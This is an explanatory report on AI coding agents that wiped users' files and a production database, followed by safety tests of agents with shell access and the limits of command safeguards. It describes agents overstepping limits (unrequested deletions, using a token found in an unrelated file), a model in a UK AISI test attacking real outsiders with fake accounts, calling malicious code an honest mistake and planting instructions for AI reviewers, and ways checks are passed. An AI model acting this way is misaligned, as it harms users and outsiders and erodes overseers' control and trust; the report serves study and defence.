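The option `-r` makes `rm` delete everything inside a directory, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. The path was the user's home directory, which on Windows holds the desktop, documents, downloads and many programs' settings. The agent then apologized for what it called a typo.

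The user complained that the agent had wiped the entire drive. Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, notes that the screenshots show an `rm` command aimed only at the user's folder, so it did not delete Windows. `rm` bypasses the Recycle Bin, and Rocky does not mention the user recovering any files.

The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `C:\Users\harih` appears as `/c/Users/harih`. Both articles suggest that the agent didn't recognise this as a home directory and took it for something temporary. A simpler explanation that also fits the agent's reply is that it may have meant a folder inside the home directory and left off the end of the path. Only the full trajectory could show which explanation is right.

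### 48,218 files behind directory links

In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, but one job was to rebuild a test environment. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes the job as updating a mirror, or second copy, of the project. He gives the fullest account of what happened:

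1. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy.
2. The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk.
3. The script left the junctions themselves in place but went through them and deleted files in the live project.
4. The script finished after 103 seconds. Only then did the agent tell the developer that it had broken something.

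The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 87 percent to the live project. The script also damaged the `.git` folder inside the project, where git keeps the project's history. That history is normally the easiest way to restore deleted files. The developer admitted having no current copy on a remote server, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable.

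Checking the paths would not have prevented this. If the junction `C:\mirror\data` leads to `C:\project\data`, the project's files can also be reached through paths that begin with `C:\mirror`, so a script that deletes only such paths would still delete them. The script has to recognise the junction and not follow it. On Linux, `rm -r` by default removes a symbolic link, the Linux counterpart of a junction, without deleting the files it leads to.

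All the figures come from the developer's own analysis. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the original Reddit post is gone.

### A deletion safeguard tested on the home directory

The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files, with gigabytes of data. In *Bad news*, a thread from August 26, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would later empty. Fable proposed a script that would detect which agents were still working and keep their files. Guillemot replied that the script seemed too complicated.

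Fable then began to review its design critically, which Guillemot hadn't asked it to do. The review twice triggered an automatic safety filter, which switched the work first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead to files elsewhere being deleted, a danger that the agent in the September case missed. It wrote a "safe" deletion script that was meant to delete only files inside `/tmp`. Opus 4.8 tested the script by running it on the home directory, which the script deleted.

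Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of 700 GB, including a week's work, and attributes it to a "variable collision", where two parts of a program use the same variable name for different things. This could cause a script to check one path and delete another.

The files Guillemot had wanted to remove from `/tmp` were still there. Many of the lost files were also on GitHub. Guillemot used Codex to piece together others from fragments left on the disk in git data, session logs and temporary copies, but the development environment built up over many years was lost.

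The test was dangerous because it used a valuable target. Testing the safeguard required a path outside `/tmp`, but a new folder with one worthless file would have shown the same fault.

The switch to an older model in the middle of a risky job may also have contributed to the deletion. 0dev's *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's 700GB Home Directory* treats the switch as the cause, while Tom's Hardware says only that it may have contributed. A single run can't show whether Fable would have chosen a safer test. Guillemot blamed Fable in the first post, but the later posts make clear that Opus 4.8 wrote and tested the script.

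### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, an agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

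1. The agent came across credentials that didn't match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
3. It used `curl` to send Railway the request `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier.
4. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups disappeared too.

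Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by April 27.

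Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway keeps them in the same volume as the data, and quoted a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The difference mattered little to a customer in an emergency, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

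Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane wrote that every token gives full access. According to Abdelwahab, Crane's token covered the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. None of the tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to one operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest suitable token might have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

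Both sides agree on which request deleted the volume and that nobody had asked for the deletion. The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot. A model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards without having followed that reasoning when it acted.

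The agent also quoted a rule against destructive git commands and admitted breaking it, although the rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting a volume. Crane's broader point still holds, because an instruction in a prompt can't stop a request that the token allows.

### Why the commands reached so far

In each case, the agent seems to have misunderstood what a name referred to. The name was a path in one case, and a link, a variable and a volume identifier in the others. OpenAI found the same problem in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the agent had tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

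Sottiaux doesn't give the commands, but the difference between a persistent session and a new shell for each command could produce this result. Suppose the agent sends these two lines as separate actions:

```
export HOME=/tmp/build
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

In a persistent session, the second command deletes the temporary directory. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, `HOME` reverts to its original value, so the second command deletes the user's home directory.

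A few stray characters can make a command delete far more than intended. Willison (2025) quotes a command from Claude Code that listed three project folders for deletion, followed by `~/`, the home directory. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's Antigravity agent reported losing files across a Windows drive. The agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \`, in which the lone backslash stands for the top of the drive.

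These are false premises, like those Zhao and colleagues found in benchmark runs. A quick look at the target would have exposed some of them. For instance, listing `/c/Users/harih/` would have shown the user's desktop and documents. In the PocketOS case, the agent would have had to query Railway to find out which environment was using the volume.

The agents that deleted local files needed only the permissions of the user's account. The PocketOS agent also needed a token, and it found one in an unrelated file that gave it access to the company's live systems.

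Deletions often also removed the history or backups needed to undo them. The September project's history was inside the project, and the PocketOS backups that Crane could see were tied to the volume. Disk recovery depends partly on the hardware. In another case, described by The CyberSec Guru, a solid-state drive had already erased the deleted blocks, so recovery programs could list the files' names but the contents were all zeros.

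The deletions were also too fast for a person to interrupt. The September script deleted about 540 files a second, so at a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost 5,400. In The CyberSec Guru's case, a deletion script ran in the background for four minutes, and the agent noticed the problem and tried to kill the process. Stopping the agent might not have helped, since Li and colleagues found that background processes can outlive both the agent and its stop command. Interrupting an agent after it has sent a request such as `volumeDelete` does not stop the deletion.

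### How far to trust a single report

These reports show that such losses happen and much about how they happen, but not how often. Sottiaux mentions a handful of reports but not the number of Codex sessions, so we can't tell whether the losses are a serious problem or a rare accident. All four cases involve Claude models, but this doesn't show that Claude deletes files more often than other models. Claude may have had more users running it in this way, and OpenAI's and Google's products have had similar failures.

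Dramatic losses are also more likely to become public. A developer has little reason to write about an agent deleting temporary files that the next build recreates. Published cases therefore leave out most small accidents and make the typical one look worse than it is.

Several articles about one case may all depend on a single witness. SC Media UK's article summarises TechRadar's, which reports the developer's Reddit post. Details can also change in retelling. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the PocketOS agent used an Amazon cloud key and then searched for the backups, but neither detail appears in Crane's account or Railway's. The PocketOS case is the best supported of the four because Crane and Railway agreed on the request that caused the loss despite their opposing interests.

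### Users' precautions and product defaults

Many readers blame the users. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Reddit commenters largely saw the September loss as the predictable result of a foolish risk. SC Media UK notes that much of the criticism concerned the missing remote backup. That criticism is fair, because an up-to-date remote copy would have protected the project whatever the script did.

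Others object to the permissions that users give their agents. This objection fits the Codex cases well, since users had typically turned on full access and were running without a sandbox or automatic review. It fits PocketOS less well. One reader commented on Tom's Hardware's article about the recovery, asking why anyone would let an agent run `volumeDelete`. Crane hadn't knowingly allowed that, but had left a powerful token in a readable file without checking what the token could do.

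Crane blames Railway for carrying out an irreversible deletion after a single request and for not warning what the token could do, and Cursor for advertising protection against destructive commands. Abdelwahab accepts part of this criticism. Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to choose more access than the job needed. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the website, but could not undo one made through the programming interface that the agent used.

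This difference had already caused trouble for another Railway customer. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer tried to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one with the same request. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer writes that the deleted volume held production data and asks for it to be recovered if possible. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The customer describes the deletion as their own mistake and doesn't mention an agent, so the default was dangerous for people as well as agents.

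Railway's customers were divided after the PocketOS loss. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether the company would change its system. One reply called the scope of Railway's tokens dangerous, while another said that customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

Users can't always turn on the protection that critics recommend. The developer in the September case worked on Windows, and Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox works there only inside WSL2, a system for running Linux under Windows. Even without the sandbox, the developer could have made a backup.

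Both sides have a point, but a safer default protects even customers who never read the documentation. Railway changed its default within about a week. It announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that customers could undo any volume deletion for 48 hours, however they had made it. An undo period is better than a typed confirmation, which an agent could supply itself. Crane wanted confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message, which would also prevent this as long as the agent couldn't read the messages.

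The new default doesn't cover every way of losing a database. Another customer later ran `DROP SCHEMA`, which deletes tables inside a database, and asked for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two situations were very different. Railway had a snapshot for PocketOS because the agent had deleted a whole volume. An agent with a database password can empty the tables without deleting the volume, and the customer then needs a separate backup.

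## Safety tests of agents with a shell

In a test, researchers can repeat a situation with one thing changed and see whether the agent still does the harm. Crane couldn't do this after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. The agent later blamed a wrong guess, but it may have deleted the database knowing that customers were using it, or obeyed an instruction that someone had hidden in a file. The log would show the same `volumeDelete` request in all three cases.

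### Three causes behind one command

Suppose the agent in the web-application example can't start its server because a colleague's program, process 97, occupies port 5000. The agent runs `kill 97`, and the colleague loses an hour of work. It could have done this for three reasons:

- Mistake: it took process 97 for its own old server.
- Overreach: it knew that the process belonged to someone else and that the user hadn't allowed it to stop the process, but it wanted the port.
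- Prompt injection: it had read hostile text, such as a comment in a project file telling it to kill process 97, and obeyed the text as if the user had written it.

The table gives the effect one would expect from three changes to the scenario on how often the agent runs the command.

| Change | Mistake | Overreach | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process list names the colleague as the owner | Much less often | About as often | About as often |
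| The user forbids stopping other people's programs | About as often | Less often | Perhaps less often |
| The researchers remove the hostile comment | No change | No change | Much less often |

A prohibition does little to prevent a mistake, because an agent that thinks a process is its own won't think the rule applies. Researchers can stop the run and ask the agent who owns the process. A correct answer shows that the agent had the information, but not that it used the information when it typed the command.

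A real case may not fit just one of these causes. An agent may hold a false belief partly because it lets the agent carry on with the task, as happened in a test in Britain in July 2026.

### The test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and ran the task 122 times. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

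On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs within an hour and later found that agents in 10 of them had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 percent, included such actions.

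In the worst run, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then decided that it could get into the target through an open-source GitHub project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when an outside developer warned publicly about the code, the agent called the problem an honest mistake and kept trying until it ran out of tokens. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

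The institute had given the agent internet access, so the agent did not break out of a sandbox. The institute had not told it to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't thought the instruction necessary. Some prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, according to XenoSpectrum, the agent tried to attack that network anyway. This broke the written rules but was what the designers intended, so counting broken rules can overstate overreach when the rules are wrong. Agents also attacked outsiders in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

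### Replays with the facts made clear

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". If it believed this, the attack might have been a mistake about who was real. The institute tested this explanation in work it summarised in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The details are in the full report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the worst run as follows:

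1. They returned to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious change and had the history summarised, as the harness had done in the original run.
2. They replaced wording that called people or systems simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its commands.
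4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

The number of clarifications took nine values, from 0 to 16, and each model had 25 replays at each value, or 225 in total. Across ten models, agents continued the attack in 42 percent of the replays, including those in which they only prepared further steps.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

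The facts about the victim made no measurable difference, while a direct prohibition cut the failure rate from 100 to 12 percent. This pattern fits overreach much better than a mistake. The prohibition still wasn't reliable, and with only 25 replays, the true failure rate under it could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

Inattention may partly explain why Mythos 5's actions differed from its answers. The summary described a plan already under way, and a model continuing that plan may never consider the clarifications, whereas a question about harm directs it to them. When the models attacked in the replays, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. An agent that doesn't consider the victim is still unsafe, but a harness might help by asking it about harm before a risky command.

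Järviniemi and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that a project containing a file of instructions for Claude must belong to a simulated character, though many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers may have been less likely to notice invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, because that conclusion was correct. But Mythos 5 also used more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, including less capable ones, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

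Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked after saying that the attack would harm a real person. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack at all. The result depends on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### A real company taken for the target

Anthropic reviewed four cases from its own cyber evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. These look more like mistakes, because the prompts wrongly told the agents they had no internet access and never stated which systems they were allowed to attack.

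In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The agent recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the agent went ahead significantly less often, so its mistaken belief that it had permission seems to have been a cause of the attack. The agent was also reckless, because it hardly ever checked this belief before acting.

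Mythos 5 behaved differently in another of the four cases, in which it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Clearer evidence that the environment was real changed what the model said about harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed each command's output to separate copies of the model, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it did so.

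Because of these incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

### How often agents start an attack

The replays began with an attack already under way. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often agents start an attack themselves. Each scenario gave the agent a cybersecurity task, a permitted target and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers recorded how far the agent went in attacking outsiders. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

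| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
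| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The agents' reasons for holding back matter as much as the low rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable agent that reasoned the same way might try, as might GPT-5.5 in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 usually held back because the attack was out of scope or harmful, which should carry over better to a setting where the attack is easy.

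GPT-5.5 also often continued the attack in the replays, so an agent that never starts an attack may still continue one it finds half finished. This matters in practice for any harness that summarises the history. UK AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research now include one for unprompted sabotage and another that gives the model a history in which an attempt has already begun.

Anthropic measured much higher rates for two of the same models. In its simulation of the incident with the malicious package, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 and 0.3 percent in the institute's scenarios. Mythos 5 did so roughly 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's task had no solution within the permitted scope, so an agent had to break the rules or give up. The undesired requests in ImpasseBench also arose in tasks that the agents had no permitted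 way to complete. Anthropic and the institute also counted different actions. Even so, their results differ too much for either figure to serve as a model's general rate of harmful behaviour.

The harness also affects the results. The institute ran its 100 scenarios without shortening the history, and Opus 4.8, which reasons at great length, filled its context window of a million tokens in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27 percent of the runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 percent. It might have gone further with a harness that summarised the history.

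### When the model suspects a test

The newer Claude models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the task was for, it named an alignment test 45 percent of the time.

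Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. Anthropic offers evidence that better training contributed. When it added more training environments designed to teach good conduct, the trained models reasoned in a less biased way on a separate evaluation. This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison between finished models, which differ in many ways. But the evaluation was also a test, so the result doesn't rule out that the training partly taught the models to behave well when they suspect they are being tested.

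An agent that suspects it is in an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that thinks the maintainer is simulated may feel free to attack, so the test could overstate the danger. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent attack rate hard to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra still attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how the model also reasoned about the limits of its task and sometimes wrongly concluded that outsiders were fair targets.

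Runs in which an agent calls its surroundings simulated should not all be discarded, because agents also say this when the surroundings are real. Mythos 5 said it about a real maintainer, and according to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real work.

Researchers most need to know how much these suspicions change behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic measures how common the suspicions are but not the direction or size of their effect. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. A choice could be anything from a change of wording to a decision not to attack, so the figure can't be used to correct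 an attack rate.

A more realistic test reduces the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed cases. The models couldn't reliably tell the runs from real use, which makes the result more believable than it would be in an obvious test, but the study covers only one kind of harm.

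### Destructive actions in ordinary work

Most users never ask an agent to attack anything, so the rate of destructive commands during ordinary coding is more relevant to them. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of Claude Mythos attempted destructive behaviour in 0.3 percent of cases in Anthropic's tests, and that it was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in tests with Claude Code.

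Whether 0.3 percent is low depends on how many similar cases an agent meets. If each case carried that risk independently, an agent would have an even chance of at least one attempt after about 230 cases:

1 − 0.997^230 ≈ 0.50.

A team running dozens of agents could reach that number within days if its daily work resembled the test cases. It would take much longer if Anthropic chose cases in which a destructive shortcut was tempting.

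A lower failure rate also doesn't guarantee less damage. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* argues that a model can improve on average while its remaining failures get worse, because people give a more capable model more autonomy and rely on it more. If the rate halves but the average failure destroys ten times as much, the expected loss is five times as high. The accidental deletions users have reported fit this concern, since the harm depended largely on what the agent's account or token could access.

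### Testing for prompt injection

An agent with a shell reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, including source files, logs, web pages and package documentation. A prompt injection test checks whether the agent treats this text as information or as a command.

For the web application, a researcher could add a comment to a project file telling the agent to delete the folder `uploads`. The user asks the agent only to fix the page. After the run, the researcher checks whether the folder still exists and whether the page works. Both checks are necessary because an agent that refuses to open any file would never follow the comment, but it wouldn't fix the page either.

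The researcher also needs runs without the comment. If the agent deletes the folder in 10 of 100 runs with the comment and 3 of 100 without it, the comment accounts for about 7 percentage points. The other 3 points come from mistakes or overreach.

A low success rate protects less well against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

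1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes *k* = 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their chances could be higher. A reported success rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in tasks where it operated a computer, both without the extra safeguards that protect its products. The *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation, but doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. In the same group of tests, it refused malicious requests less often than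 any other model. Harmful requests from users are misuse rather than prompt injection, so a model can resist hostile text in a file and still help a hostile user.

The July incident also showed that agents can produce such text. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the agent tried to plant instructions for AI systems that review code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. UK AISI found that later agents discovered and used these accounts.

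It isn't clear whether those later agents were obeying the messages or would have overreached anyway, since the messages offered help with a task they already had. The institute could find out by rerunning them without the messages. Because of the exchange, Mythos 5's 43 runs were also not fully independent, so the 21 percent rate is less certain than it would be from 43 independent runs.

The result of an injection test also depends on the agent's permissions. If the shell's account can't write to `uploads`, the folder survives even if the agent runs the deletion command. A test that checks only the folder would then pass the model, although the operating system prevented the deletion. The same model would fail on a developer's laptop where the account owns the folder, so a useful test records both the attempted command and its effect.

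## Safeguards on command execution

Suppose the web application saves finished pages in a cache folder, and the agent wants to empty the folder before it runs the test again. A variable called `CACHE` holds the folder's location, so the agent writes:

```
rm -rf "$CACHE"/*
```

The shell replaces `$CACHE` with the variable's value before it starts `rm`, and the result depends on that value:

- If the value is `/home/agent/site/cache`, the command deletes the saved pages, as intended.
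- If someone has pointed the variable at `/home/agent/site/uploads`, it deletes the pictures that customers have uploaded.
- If the variable is empty, the shell runs `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete every file the account can reach. This can happen when the agent set the variable in an earlier command and the harness starts a new shell for each one.

The agent writes the same text in all three cases, so a safeguard that checks only the text must block either all three or none.

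### What the agent's account allows

*Ring-0 by Default* is named after the processor mode in which an operating system's core runs with full control of the machine. Li and colleagues argue that agents are in a similar position because any command the model writes runs with the user's full permissions, whether the idea came from the user, a web page or a file. The comparison is loose, since an ordinary account can't change the operating system's core.

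Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents. They found that 11 work in essentially the same way and 65 are missing, mostly protections such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and rollback. They reached 84 of the verdicts by analysing documentation and design. They also tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which changed two verdicts from missing to partly present.

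In the tests, permission checks applied to individual tools rather than to everything the agent could do. With approvals switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell tool could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. A limit on the file tool would therefore not block an `rm` command run through the shell. In all 45 runs, helper agents had the same permissions as the agent that started them.

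A rule in the prompt, such as "never delete anything outside the project", is weaker still. Li and colleagues apply James Anderson's 1972 standard: a check must cover every access, the program it governs must not be able to change it, and it must be simple enough to verify. A prompt rule meets none of these requirements, because it works only if the model follows it.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules and with an enforced gate that refuses forbidden requests. Agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 gated steps, and the gate refused every one. Without the gate and with a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The study's preset analysis reached no verdict on any comparison, so these counts don't measure how much a written rule helps, but they show that an enforced gate can stop an agent that ignores a boundary.

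### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for an answer. For the cache command, the user sees `$CACHE` but not its value, and would have to look up the value to judge the command. Claude Code's prompt also includes a short description, but one like "Empty the page cache" would be equally reassuring in all three cases.

Most users don't examine prompts closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when they read what they are approving.

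In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. That difference is less likely to explain the decline within a session.

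Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent had either used the permission-bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. In Claude Code, clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that, according to Anthropic, applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, so one approval can still apply months later.

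Bui defends saving approvals across sessions, arguing that users who have to approve the same commands every session get tired of it and switch to approving everything. This seems right for narrow rules, but it is a poor defence of the broad ones that Claude Code users often write, such as a rule that allows any Python program.

### Rules that match the command's text

OpenDev decides which commands need a prompt by combining an autonomy level with a list of rules. Bui describes three levels:

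- **Manual** asks about every tool call.
- **Semi-Auto** runs read-only commands such as `ls` and `git status` and asks about writes.
- **Auto** approves everything.

OpenDev checks its rules in order of priority, and the first match determines whether it runs a command, refuses it, asks the user or makes the user edit it. A rule can match a whole command, its beginning or a text pattern. A fourth type, the danger rule, always refuses the command. The default danger rules cover patterns such as `rm -rf /`, `rm -rf *` and `chmod 777`, which gives every account full access to a file. They stay active at every level, and users can't override them.

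These permanent rules are useful because they still apply when a user has chosen Auto. But they can miss the cache command, which becomes `rm -rf /` only when the shell fills in an empty variable, after OpenDev has checked it. In Auto, OpenDev could therefore run the command without asking. A simple pattern can also be too broad. If `rm -rf /` matches any command that begins with that text, it blocks `rm -rf /home/agent/site/cache`, which names the right folder in full.

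A more elaborate program can analyse the command's structure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes how OpenCode parses every shell command, identifies the paths in file commands and asks the user for permission if any path is outside the project. OpenCode has no list of dangerous commands and no operating-system sandbox. By default it allows everything inside the project, so if it recognised the uploads folder as the target, it would allow the deletion.

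Better patterns can't make a list of forbidden commands complete, because a shell is a programming language and there are many ways to write a command with the same effect. A command can also start a script. `./clean.sh` gives only the script's name, and the file may contain anything, including changes made after the user approved it. Reading the script helps, but Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no program can correctly decide for every script whether it will delete a file.

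Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that a rule denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". A list of permitted commands leads to more prompts than a list of forbidden ones, but it is safer because an unfamiliar command prompts the user for approval instead of running by default.

Text checks can still catch common accidents. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that Claude Code treats `rm -rf "$CACHE"/*` as a possible deletion of the whole disk, because the variable might be empty. No rule that allows commands can approve it. In auto mode, a user at the terminal gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. The agent can pass this check by rewriting the command:

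```
rm -rf "${CACHE:?}"/*
```

The added characters make the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty. This rules out the worst of the three cases, but if `CACHE` points to the uploads folder, the command passes the check and deletes the pictures.

Bui prefers to leave unsafe tools out of the list the model receives, so that the agent cannot call them. In OpenDev's planning mode, for example, the agent has only read-only tools. This works well for tools with one function, but a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so removing it to block `rm` also blocks `pytest`.

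### Classifiers that judge a command

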